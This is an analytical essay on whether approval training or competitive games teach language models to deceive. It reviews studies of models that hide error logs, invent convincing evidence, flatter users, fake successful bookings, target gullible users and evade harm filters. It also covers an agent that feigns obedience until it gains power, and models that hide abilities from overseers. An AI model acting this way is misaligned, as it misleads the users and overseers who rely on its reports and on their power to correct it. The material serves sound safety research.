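In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each task, a model wrote competing messages, twenty simulated people chose between them, and the model then trained on the winner. Harmful content rose in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. The share of sales pitches by one model, Qwen, that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, and disinformation in its posts rose from 1.66% to as much as 4.79%. The exception was Llama, whose posts contained less disinformation after training. El and Zou call this competition, but the reward is an audience's approval, and neither message responds to the other. The procedure is close to how preferences are collected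 for RLHF, and the comparison is with the same models before this training. The experiment shows that optimizing for approval can make a model more misleading, which people on both sides of the dispute can accept.

### Would later training remove the motive?

A developer who trains a model on games will normally give it approval training too, perhaps afterwards. Ngo doubts that this would be enough. He describes an agent that learned to amass resources during long multi-agent training, because resources were useful in almost every situation, and then gets a little further training to act as a company's chief executive. The agent could lose its desire for resources, or it could work out that the best way to get them is to pretend to be obedient until it has more power. It would look like a good chief executive either way. Ngo thinks the pretense is more likely because it takes only one extra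 inference, while losing the desire means removing a goal that training had reinforced many times.

Today's language models are trained in a different order, however. In Ngo's account, multi-agent play is the long early stage, and useful work comes in a short stage at the end. A chat assistant spends its long stage predicting human text, and any games come later. If a short stage can rarely change a model's motives, then a short stage of Werewolf should rarely create bad ones. Anyone who fears that a few weeks of games would change a model's character needs to explain why a few weeks of approval training could not change it back.

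Competitive training could add a new kind of risk for two reasons. First, as Ngo argues, a model can satisfy its evaluators without giving up the motive. Second, practice in games could make a model's lies hard enough to notice that approval training rewards them. With the rewards in the earlier example, misleading a rater raised the model's expected reward only when the chance of being noticed was below 20%. If raters used to notice 30% of the model's lies and practice in games cut this to 15%, approval training would switch from punishing lying to rewarding it. This would happen only if the skill learned against players also worked on raters.

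Ngo's remedy was to train agents to obey human instructions during the long stage, including instructions that go against what they already want. One reader answered that such agents might learn to obey only because obedience helped them survive and gather resources, which is the chief executive problem again. Ngo accepted the concern but hoped it would make a large difference whether the new training started 20% or 99% of the way through.

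The questions that Hammond and colleagues call "largely unanswered" include whether agents rewarded for relative performance become more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance, and whether such effects survive later fine-tuning.

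## Whether predicting an evaluator and exploiting beliefs are different training targets

A model that knows what someone believes can adapt to that belief, as a tutor does when a student has misunderstood fractions. It can also try to change the belief, either by teaching the student fractions or by convincing the student that a wrong answer is right. If approval training rewarded only adapting, while competitive games rewarded changing beliefs, the two would have different targets, and there would be a strong case that competition adds a new kind of risk.

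### Responding to a belief and controlling it

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define the two uses precisely in *Agent Incentives*. They draw a decision problem as a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The points in the diagram are the agent's decision, its utility (the quantity that training maximizes), and facts about the world. An agent has a response incentive on a variable if every optimal policy reacts to it, meaning that in some situation a change in the variable would change the decision. It has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its utility depends on the effect its decision has on that variable. The test is whether the agent's expected utility would change if it could choose its effect on the variable separately from the other effects of its decision. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive exactly when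 a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility.

One example is a system that picks posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the system may gain by changing the opinions. It might show posts that stir up strong emotions because emotional users click more predictably. The system can't change the opinions the user held at the start, so it can only respond to those.

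The same analysis applies to approval training. An evaluator's politics and tastes exist before the model writes anything, so the model can only respond to them, and only if the prompt contains clues. The evaluator's belief about the answer forms after the model has written it, so the model can't respond to that belief but can shape it through the answer. Because the belief determines the score, an approval-trained model can have a control incentive, meaning that it gains by changing what its evaluator believes.

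A model can earn a higher score by changing the rater's beliefs without deceiving the rater, for example by explaining a correct proof clearly enough for the rater to follow.

A formula from research on games shows how much of each kind of training runs through beliefs. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, study games in which players have secret roles, and they divide the effect of changing a player's policy into two parts:

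effect on the player's result = direct term + shaping term

The direct term is an action's effect on reward with the other players' beliefs held fixed, and the shaping term is its effect through changing those beliefs. When a model trains on mathematics problems with known answers, only the direct term exists. Werewolf has both, since a vote counts under the rules and also gives the other players information. When a person scores an answer, the answer affects the score only through that person's impression of it, so the whole effect is shaping. By this measure, approval training depends more on other people's beliefs than Werewolf does.

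Estimating a belief is also separate from deciding how to use it. In *BEDA*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to estimate which facts the other speaker knew, then used the estimates to choose what a language model should talk about. In one game, a keeper tries to send a burglar to the wrong container, and the system chose true facts that the burglar probably didn't know. In another, two players try to identify a mutual friend, and the system chose facts that both probably knew. The estimates raised the keeper's success rate from 52.7% to 73.3% with GPT-4.1-nano, and the success rate for finding the friend from 10.7% to 41.1% with GPT-3.5. Random estimates gave only 59.3% and 14.3%, so most of the gain came from the information in the estimates. The researchers wrote the rule for using the beliefs, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward selects it.

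Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams can't show how strong an incentive is. Approval training and Werewolf both allow a model to gain by changing others' beliefs, and comparing them requires working out when the model gains more by causing a false belief than a true one.

### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes approval training in which the rater sees only part of what the model did. In its standard example, an agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. The rater assigns a probability to each course of events that could have produced the log, then judges the agent by the probability-weighted average of their values.

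For any course of events s, let G(s) be its true value and G_obs(s) the value the rater assigns after seeing the log. Let J(π) and J_obs(π) be the averages of these two quantities when the agent follows policy π. Standard RLHF treats the ratings as if the rater had seen everything, so it ends up maximizing J_obs, which measures how good the agent's work looks. Lang and colleagues then define two kinds of error:

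E⁺(π) = average of max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)), the amount by which the rater overestimates the agent

E⁻(π) = average of max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)), the amount by which the rater underestimates it

The definitions compare each policy with a reference policy, the one with the highest true value J. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its overestimation error E⁺ and its apparent value J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows overjustification if its underestimation error E⁻ and its true value J are both lower than the reference policy's, because it gives up true performance to show how well it is doing. Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, gave a childhood example of both in Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child whose parents have told him to clean the house shows deceptive inflation if he sweeps the dirt under the couch. He shows overjustification if he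 keeps carrying the broom through the living room so that his parents see him working, which takes longer and disturbs them.

Their main theorem concerns cases where the policy that looks best to the rater is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best. In every such case, the policy that looks best shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For any policy,

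E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so J_obs − J is larger for it. E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger too, so E⁺ is higher or E⁻ is lower. A higher E⁺ together with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with a lower J is overjustification.

The theorem therefore says what kind of failure to expect if RLHF picks the wrong policy. It doesn't say how often that happens or how much harm it does. It also depends on several assumptions:

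- The same events always produce the same log.
- The rater chooses between two logs by the usual RLHF formula, in which only the gap between expected values matters.
- The developer has unlimited comparisons.
- The agent affects the log only through what it does on the computer, so it doesn't tell the rater in its own words how the work went.

The last assumption fits an agent working in the background better than it fits a chatbot, because a chatbot's answer is mostly its own account. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't compute expected values this way, but they expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

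They also tested the installation example with a simulated rater and an agent that could suppress error messages. When the log contained no message about a package, the rater thought that the agent had either hidden a failure or never tried to install it. RLHF taught the agent to suppress errors when the rater thought a hidden failure was unlikely enough, and the threshold matched the theory's prediction. In a second example, a successful installation left no message. When the rater was too suspicious of silence, the agent produced long logs that the rater didn't want to read.

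When given a correct description of the rater's beliefs, the learning algorithm learned the truly best policy in three of four test settings, while standard RLHF learned it in none. In the fourth setting, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation looked the same to the rater whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so the ratings contained no information about how much the rater disliked the suppression.

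Evaluator modeling and belief exploitation are distinct even within approval training, because an agent can exploit an evaluator's beliefs without predicting the evaluator. The robotic hand that only appeared to grasp an object is one example. Emmons told Filan that the definition of deceptive inflation deliberately leaves out what the agent knows or intends. An agent that finds by trial and error that quiet logs score well meets that definition.

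### A program that fails four times in ten

An example shows when hiding errors raises a model's score. Suppose a model writes programs that work 60% of the time. Each run produces a log, and the model can delete the errors so that a failed run looks like a successful one. The evaluator sees only the log and gives a score equal to p, the probability that the program works given the log.

If the model shows every log, the evaluator sees a clean log 60% of the time and scores it 1, and sees an error 40% of the time and scores it 0, so the average score is 0.6.

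If the model deletes every error, the log is always clean. A naive evaluator assumes the log is complete, so p is always 1 and the average score is 1.0. An informed evaluator knows the model deletes errors, so a clean log carries no information, and both p and the average score stay at 0.6.

Hiding only some errors doesn't help against the informed evaluator either. If the model hides a share h of its failures, a clean log appears with probability 0.6 + 0.4h, and after seeing one the evaluator believes that the program works with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4h). The product is 0.6 for any h. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that J_obs equals J if an ideal reasoner knows the agent's policy, a case they call unrealistic.

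Relative to the honest policy, hiding from the naive evaluator is deceptive inflation, because E⁺ rises from 0 to 0.4 and the apparent value rises from 0.6 to 1.0. With the informed evaluator, E⁺ and E⁻ both rise to 0.24, because the evaluator overrates the broken programs and underrates the working ones. These errors cancel, so the apparent value doesn't rise and hiding isn't deceptive inflation here, although the evaluator knows less about each program than under the honest policy.

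The result changes if the evaluator can only approve or reject. Suppose the evaluator approves whenever p is at least 0.5, and approval is worth 1. Showing every log still earns 0.6. If the model hides every error, the informed evaluator believes that each program has a 60% chance of working and approves all of them. Hiding now earns 1.0, even though the evaluator knows the model hides errors and correctly estimates how often the programs fail.

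| Score for belief p | Model shows every log | Model hides errors, naive evaluator | Model hides errors, informed evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1 if p is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| p² | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.36 |

Economists call the study of this problem Bayesian persuasion. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines when a sender can gain by choosing what a rational receiver gets to learn, if the receiver knows how the sender chose it. Bayes' rule requires that the receiver's beliefs, averaged over everything the receiver might see, equal the receiver's initial belief, which is 0.6 in the example. If the score is proportional to belief, the average score is therefore fixed too. Otherwise, the sender can gain by controlling how beliefs spread around their average. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that revealing everything is best for the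 sender when the score curves upward with belief, as p² does, and that revealing nothing is best when it curves downward. The sender therefore does best by revealing everything to an evaluator who gives extra credit for near-certainty.

"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge starts with a 30% belief that the defendant is guilty and convicts if that belief reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that indicates guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of innocent ones. It indicates guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases, and half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. In the same way, a model whose programs worked 30% of the time could win approval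 for 60% of them by hiding 3/7 of its failures.

The comparison is imperfect because the prosecutor has to choose the investigation in advance and report whatever it finds, while a model may decide whether to delete an error after seeing it. If the evaluator approves programs with clean logs, the model does best to hide every failure. But then a program with a clean log has only a 30% chance of working, so the evaluator should reject it. This problem doesn't arise in the example with the 60% program, because the evaluator should approve programs with clean logs even if the model hides every failure.

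How closely real approval training resembles the yes-or-no case depends on the raters. A thumbs-up, or a rubric item on whether the program works, is a yes-or-no judgement. But if raters use different cut-offs, or are unsure near the cut-off, the share who approve rises gradually with belief, and a reward model trained on their votes learns that gradual rise. In the formula that Lang and colleagues use, the noise in raters' choices lets the reward model recover a score proportional to belief. The language model gains most from withholding information from an informed evaluator when all raters share a sharp cut-off.

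### A bluff worth a third of a chip

In a very simple form of poker, two players each put 1 chip into the pot. Player one draws either a high card or a low card with equal probability, and player two holds a middle card that both can see. Player one may check, in which case the better card wins the pot, or bet 1 more chip. If player one bets, player two may fold and give up the pot, or call by adding 1 chip, after which the better card wins. Player one always bets with the high card, since betting can only add to the winnings. Player one's remaining choice is whether to bluff by betting with the low card.

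In *The Endgame in Poker*, Ferguson and Ferguson solve this game for any bet size and any chance of a winning card by finding the strategies that make each player indifferent between their two moves.

Suppose player two folds to a bet with probability f. With the low card, player one loses 1 chip by checking. By betting, player one wins 1 chip if player two folds and loses 2 if player two calls, for an average of f − 2(1 − f) = 3f − 2. Checking and betting are equally good when 3f − 2 = −1, so f = 1/3. Player two therefore calls two thirds of the time.

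Suppose player one bets the low card with probability k. For every high-card bet there are k bluffs, so a bet is a bluff with probability k / (1 + k). Player two loses 1 chip by folding. By calling, player two loses 2 chips to a high card and wins 2 from a bluff, for an average of (−2 + 2k) / (1 + k). Calling and folding have the same average result when k = 1/3, so player one bluffs with a third of the low cards, and a quarter of all bets are bluffs.

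With the high card, player one wins 1 chip the third of the time that player two folds and 2 chips otherwise, an average of 5/3. With the low card, player one loses 1 chip on average whether checking or bluffing. The two cards are equally likely, so player one earns (5/3 − 1) / 2 = 1/3 of a chip per hand. If player one never bluffs, player two learns that every bet means a high card and always folds to it. Player one then wins 1 chip with the high card and loses 1 with the low card, an average of 0.

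Concealment is worth more when the stakes are higher. Ferguson and Ferguson's formulas show that with a bet of 2 chips, player one bluffs with half of the low cards and earns half a chip per hand.

The bluff resembles the hidden error log. Player two can only call or fold, much as the yes-or-no evaluator can only approve or reject. Player two correctly believes that after a bet there is a 75% chance that player one holds the high card, but still loses a third of a chip per hand, just as the informed evaluator still approves broken programs. Player one and the model can both profit without the other party being mistaken on average, because that party has incomplete information and must choose between two actions.

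### Frozen and adapting evaluators

The informed evaluator discussed so far knows the model's policy, but in most approval training the evaluator is a frozen reward model that reflects only past ratings. Everitt and colleagues propose a similar remedy for the system that picks posts. If the system is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, it gains nothing by changing the real user's opinions. By the same reasoning, a policy trained against a frozen reward model has no incentive to control any real person's beliefs.

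However, they add the condition that the predictions must reflect what the user would have clicked on before the posts changed the user's opinions. Approval training can fail to meet the equivalent condition. If the original raters trusted clean logs, the reward model has learned to score them highly. The policy then learns to delete errors from the logs, even though no person reads its answers during training.

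Collecting new ratings doesn't necessarily make the model honest again. Suppose raters discover that the model deletes errors, and the developer fits a new reward model that gives every clean log 0.6 and every log with an error 0. A model that keeps hiding errors now earns 0.6, down from 1.0. A model that goes back to showing them averages only 0.36, because 60% of its logs are clean. It would average 0.6 only if the evaluator knew it had become honest and scored its clean logs 1.0 again. Distrusting clean logs reduces the gain from hiding errors, but the model still does better by hiding them. To remove the incentive, the evaluator needs a way to check whether the log is complete, such as a copy the model can't edit.

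Freezing matters in the card game too. Player one's average winnings per hand, if both players follow fixed rules, are:

| | Player two always folds to a bet | Player two always calls |
|---|---|---|
| **Player one bets only the high card** | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Player one bets both cards** | 1 | 0 |

A model learns to bluff every time against an opponent that always folds, earning 1 chip per hand, and never to bluff against one that always calls. If the players take turns adapting, their strategies cycle. When player one always bluffs, player two learns to call, so player one stops bluffing. Player two then learns to fold, and player one starts bluffing again. The only strategies that neither player has a reason to change are for player one to bluff with one in three low cards and for player two to call two in three bets.

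Bluffing also depends on the opponent's ability to adapt. If the opponent's calling rate is fixed at exactly two in three, player one earns 1/3 of a chip per hand whether or not it bluffs, so training does not favor bluffing. Bluffing is valuable against an opponent that can learn, because that opponent would stop calling a player who never bluffed. An adapting opponent therefore gives player one a reason to bluff sometimes, but reduces the most player one can earn by bluffing from 1 chip per hand to 1/3.

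### What only competition rewards

Competitive games have four features that might teach a model something new: an opponent that adapts, hidden information, reward for the other player's error, and the chance to read a particular opponent during play. Three of these also occur in approval training.

Hidden information gives a model the same opportunity to gain in the card game and under evaluation. Player one would not gain a third of a chip if player two could see the card, just as deleting errors would not help if the evaluator could see the complete log. In both cases, limiting the other party to two actions adds to the opportunity.

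Reading a particular opponent during play is what Everitt and colleagues call a response incentive. The opponent's habits affect their early bets, which the model sees before it decides on its next one. A chatbot can read a user in the same way if they talk for several turns and the user rates the whole conversation. Approval training on single answers doesn't create this incentive because it has only one turn.

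Adaptation doesn't separate the two kinds of training either, since evaluators and opponents can each be frozen or adapting.

The two targets differ in which errors by the evaluator or opponent they reward. An approval-trained model benefits from an evaluator's error only when the error raises its score, so a model whose program works benefits if the evaluator knows it works. In the card game, player one benefits when player two overestimates a low card and folds, but also when player two underestimates a high card and calls. A high card earns 1 chip if player two recognizes it and 2 if player two mistakes the bet for a bluff. The game therefore rewards a player for making a high card look low as well as a low card look high, while approval training rewards only looking good.

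Under approval training, the model can also raise its score honestly by writing better programs. With a naive evaluator, hiding errors adds 0.4 to the score if the programs work 60% of the time, 0.1 if they work 90% of the time, and nothing if they always work. Player one can't improve the cards, so concealment is worth a third of a chip per hand however well player one plays.

A game's payoffs determine whether a player is rewarded for the other player's errors. Sane and colleagues' method gives no bonus for deceiving, unlike an earlier method they compare it with. It calculates how a player's actions would change the other players' beliefs, and the game's own reward determines which changes are worth making. The method favors hiding the player's role from opponents and revealing it to allies, and it can do both at once in games that have opponents and allies. A cooperative game can therefore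 train a model to influence beliefs without rewarding it for others' errors. In Liao and colleagues' negotiation game, the weight λ sets how much the other player's score counts, so it also controls whether a player benefits from the other's errors.

Approval training already rewards a model for looking better than it is whenever the evaluator sees too little or votes yes or no, and this is the danger most familiar to overseers. Competition adds a reward for being underestimated. For example, card games and hidden-role games reward players for concealing their strength from opponents. This would become a risk to overseers only if the model carried the habit over to them. It could then hide dangerous abilities and pass tests it ought to fail.

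## What models learn about evaluators from approval training alone

Theory shows when approval training gives a model an incentive to look better than it is, and experiments can test whether language models learn to do this and what they learn.

A model can exploit evaluators in two ways. It can pick up surface features that tend to score well, such as a confident tone or a quotation after every claim, and use them out of habit. Or it can form an explicit internal estimate of what the evaluator knows and wants, and fit its answer to that. Both may produce the same text during training, but they lead to different behavior when the model detects that the evaluator has changed. If the new evaluator is a statistician who checks every figure, a model that invents statistics out of habit will keep doing so, while one that relies on an estimate of the evaluator will stop.

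If approval training mostly teaches models surface features, it has taught them less about reading others than some people assume when they argue that competition adds little risk. A habit that pleases raters is of little use in Werewolf, so games might teach models a good deal that is new, unless they already learned it in pretraining.

### Wrong answers that people accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and much-cited experiment with human evaluators. The researchers trained two models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve algorithm problems. Both tasks come with an answer key, so the researchers could compare what people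 approved with what was correct.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbots' answers. For the programs, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for its problem. This fixed rule agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63).

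The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. These evaluators judged outputs from before and after the reinforcement learning without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question, with the passage available, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. The researchers paid them more for correct verdicts.

| What the training rewarded | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
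|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, scored by the reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Answers, scored by the Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs that pass the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column compares the two versions of the model only on problems that both got wrong. A "not sure" answer counted as rejecting the output, so some of the increase comes from evaluators moving from doubt to mild confidence. On the programs, evaluators made most of the new mistakes at 75% confidence.

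The evaluators had not simply become more lenient. If about half the answers were correct both before and after training, the approval and error figures in the first row imply that they also accepted correct answers about 10 points less often after training. They were not putting in less effort either, since they spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds against 540).

The evaluators' comments suggest what changed with training. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's evidence looked relevant and included convincing statistics. It also stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. After training, the programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and wrong ones often passed every test that an evaluator wrote. One such program passed all four of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of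 the tests in the answer key.

In a control run, Wen and colleagues replaced the imperfect rewards with the answer key. The question-answering model earned reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. On 160 of the 250 problems in the main study, correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than in the main study. Reinforcement learning by itself therefore doesn't make a model's errors much more convincing. In the question-answering task, though, the control also removed any reward for the argument, so the model had nothing to gain from persuasive writing. Evaluators often found its explanations weak and marked themselves unsure. Rewarding convincing arguments for correct answers would have made a closer comparison.

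### Passages that neither the model nor its judge could read

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that flaws in the training had produced much of the effect. The training program cut each passage so short that 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, according to their check with GPT-4o. The reward models never received the passage, only the question, the two answers and the model's argument. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup for the Chatbot Arena reward model, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, yet its score kept rising.

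They then gave the whole passage to both the model and its reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it at about 50%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the score rose.

Without the passage, the model couldn't find the right answer, so it could raise its score only by arguing better for a guess. When it was given the passage, it could also raise its score by answering correctly, and it learned to do so.

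Wen's team replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that common reinforcement-learning software cuts long texts in this way, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long article. The second argument is somewhat convincing, because evaluators often have only partial information and theory predicts problems when they do. It does not explain why a developer would hide the passage from the model that has to answer the question. Wen's team also called the setup a "model organism", a model built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it. One reader objected that the original paper had presented the training as ordinary practice and that later papers had cited it as such.

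Chandna and colleagues' challenge is limited because they corrected only one of the three setups, lacked the budget to correct the others, and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They also measured how often the corrected model was right but not how convincing it was when wrong, and both could increase. Suppose accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, as in the corrected run, while people's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study. Out of every 100 answers, people would accept about 24 wrong ones before training and 20 afterwards, so they would be misled less often even though wrong answers had become more convincing.

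Chandna and colleagues found that the training on programs cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have favored dense code. They wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on the programs. They also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

The human results still support a narrower claim than the one Wen and colleagues made. They show that a model trained against a judge that couldn't check its arguments also misled people who had the passage and three minutes to use it. We don't yet know how often ordinary RLHF has this effect when the model and the reward model both receive the information they need.

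Neither task required the model to have an explicit picture of its evaluators. The reward models were fixed and the model received no information about the people behind them, so it could learn that quotations and statistics score well without learning why. This is clearer in the programming task, where no person read the code during training and the two tests checked only what each program printed. Confusing readers could not have earned reward, so the model cannot have learned to write unreadable code as a way of misleading them. The unreadability was a side effect, perhaps of the length limit, that made the evaluators' work harder.

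Wen and colleagues suggest that the programming model may have learned to predict the tests that people write. The simpler explanation is that it learned to handle easy inputs, which are what people usually test. An experimenter could check which explanation is right by telling the model that the next evaluator favors very large or empty inputs. Only a model that predicts evaluators' tests would write its code differently in response.

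### Finding the users who reward bad advice

Hired raters usually judge a single answer, and the model knows nothing about them. But users reveal things about themselves as they talk. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studies what happens when developers train models directly on users' ratings.

They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already received safety training. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. At each round, the training treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as though they had received a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as though they had received a thumbs-down. The model talked with these users in four settings:

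- Some users came for a kind of therapy and wanted encouragement in a harmful habit, such as gambling or heavy drinking.
- Some asked the model to book a ticket or a table, but the booking tool always failed, and only the model could see the error.
- Some were unsure whether to try something risky.
- Some asked political questions in a way that revealed their own opinions.

Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging the harmful habits, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the dangers of risky choices, and agreeing with extreme political views. The booking case resembles the example of the program with a deletable error log.

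In these first runs every user would reward bad behavior, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed in users who gave sensible feedback. The model could tell the two kinds apart from a short description of each user, which suggested that the "gameable" ones were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

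Treating users selectively raises a model's average rating for the same reason that lying does when the chance of detection is low. If 2% of users are gameable and the model has no clues about which ones, encouraging everyone's habits would raise its average rating only if each gameable user's rating rose by more than 49 times as much as anyone else's fell. When a clear clue makes the model nearly certain which users are gameable, it gets the highest average rating by treating them differently.

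Approval training comes closest to teaching a model to read a particular opponent in one variant of the experiment by Williams and colleagues, which gave gameable and other users identical descriptions and opening messages. The model could tell them apart only by how the conversation went. Half the users were gameable, and the model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with them and 20% of conversations with the rest. It was inferring something about each user during the conversation, though with many mistakes, and it learned to do this without training against an opponent. The conversations lasted only a couple of turns, because training on longer ones was too unstable to produce stronger effects.

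Another variant suggests that a model can target gameable users without understanding what makes them easy to influence. The researchers removed the hints about gullibility and made favorite color the only difference, so that gameable users preferred red and the others blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and learned it faster than it had learned to target the gullible. Williams and colleagues suspect that calling a user gullible may make a model more careful, which slows its discovery of the harmful behavior. The identical-description variant does not show that the model understands gullibility either, since an eager second message could serve as the cue just as a color did.

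When Williams and colleagues had a trained model reason in a private scratchpad before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often it showed a willingness to manipulate the user toward that supposed good. This suggests that the model had an explicit picture of the user but doesn't establish it, because training had rewarded only the replies, and language models often write reasons that are not what produced their answers. An experimenter could test this better by training a model on users described as gullible, then introducing users who showed the same weakness only in their behavior. A model that had learned what gullibility is would target these users too, unlike one that had learned to respond to certain words in the description.

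Attempts to prevent the harm show that approval training can favor behavior that overseers miss. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming false bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. With the lies filtered out, these evasive conversations earned the best ratings among those left in the data. The model could learn this without knowing that a filter existed. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also failed to distinguish the model that targeted 2% of users from the model before training. Mixing in safety data improved some test scores but did not remove the behavior.

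The researchers used simulated users prompted to be gameable and a booking tool that never worked. Their experiments show that the behavior can arise, but they don't measure how common it would be among real customers. Williams and colleagues point out that hired raters are harder to exploit in this way. Unless the raters talk with the model themselves, it knows nothing about them and can learn only what works on raters in general. Carroll, who worked on this study and on the critique of Wen and colleagues, thinks that training on users' ratings is dangerous but that the evidence against ordinary RLHF is weak.

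### A released model that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon found that it agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model endorsed users' doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

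The update had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, several changes that had looked beneficial individually combined to weaken the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought that user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favor agreeable replies. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

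A sum of two rewards shows how this can happen:

total reward = w₁ · (main reward) + w₂ · (user rating)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main reward and 2 points higher on user ratings. The frank reply gets the higher combined reward as long as the weight on user ratings (w₂) is less than half the weight on the main reward (w₁). Above that point, the flattering reply scores higher, even if neither reward has changed.

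Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small share of users, who liked it. But a training reward based on users' ratings had already selected for replies that users like. A few expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead because users had reacted well. The people who could have stopped the release were relying on the same kind of approval that had helped cause the problem, so the model did not need to deceive them, or to represent them at all.

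OpenAI's update is the best evidence that approval training can push a widely used model toward telling people what they want to hear, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI gives no separate figures for each change. A general habit of agreeing is enough to explain the behavior, since an agreeable tone pleases many users even if the model has no estimate of who they are. Memory could in principle let the model tailor its flattery, because it gives the model facts about a particular user. OpenAI saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse but had no evidence that it did so broadly. To look for tailored flattery, a tester could send the model the same business plan from two accounts, one with a stored note that the user values blunt criticism and one with a note that the user is easily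 hurt. General agreeableness would produce similar praise for both.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Anthropic has shown that a language model can hold explicit beliefs about its evaluators and act on them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), its researchers trained a model on invented documents about the preferences of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. The model then catered to preferences it knew about only from the documents. Because the researchers supplied both the beliefs and the motive to act on them, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces either.

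In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a way to look for a picture of the evaluator in models that nobody had trained to have one. They train two copies of the same model on invented documents about a grader, the automated process that scores outputs in training. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards a certain behavior, and the other's describe one that rewards the opposite. Both copies then get the same task. If the model relies on habit, the copies should behave much the same, so the gap between them measures how far its behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognize it as a test.

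In one task, a model has promised a supervisor to be honest, and it can complete the work only by breaking the promise. Højmark and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
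|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

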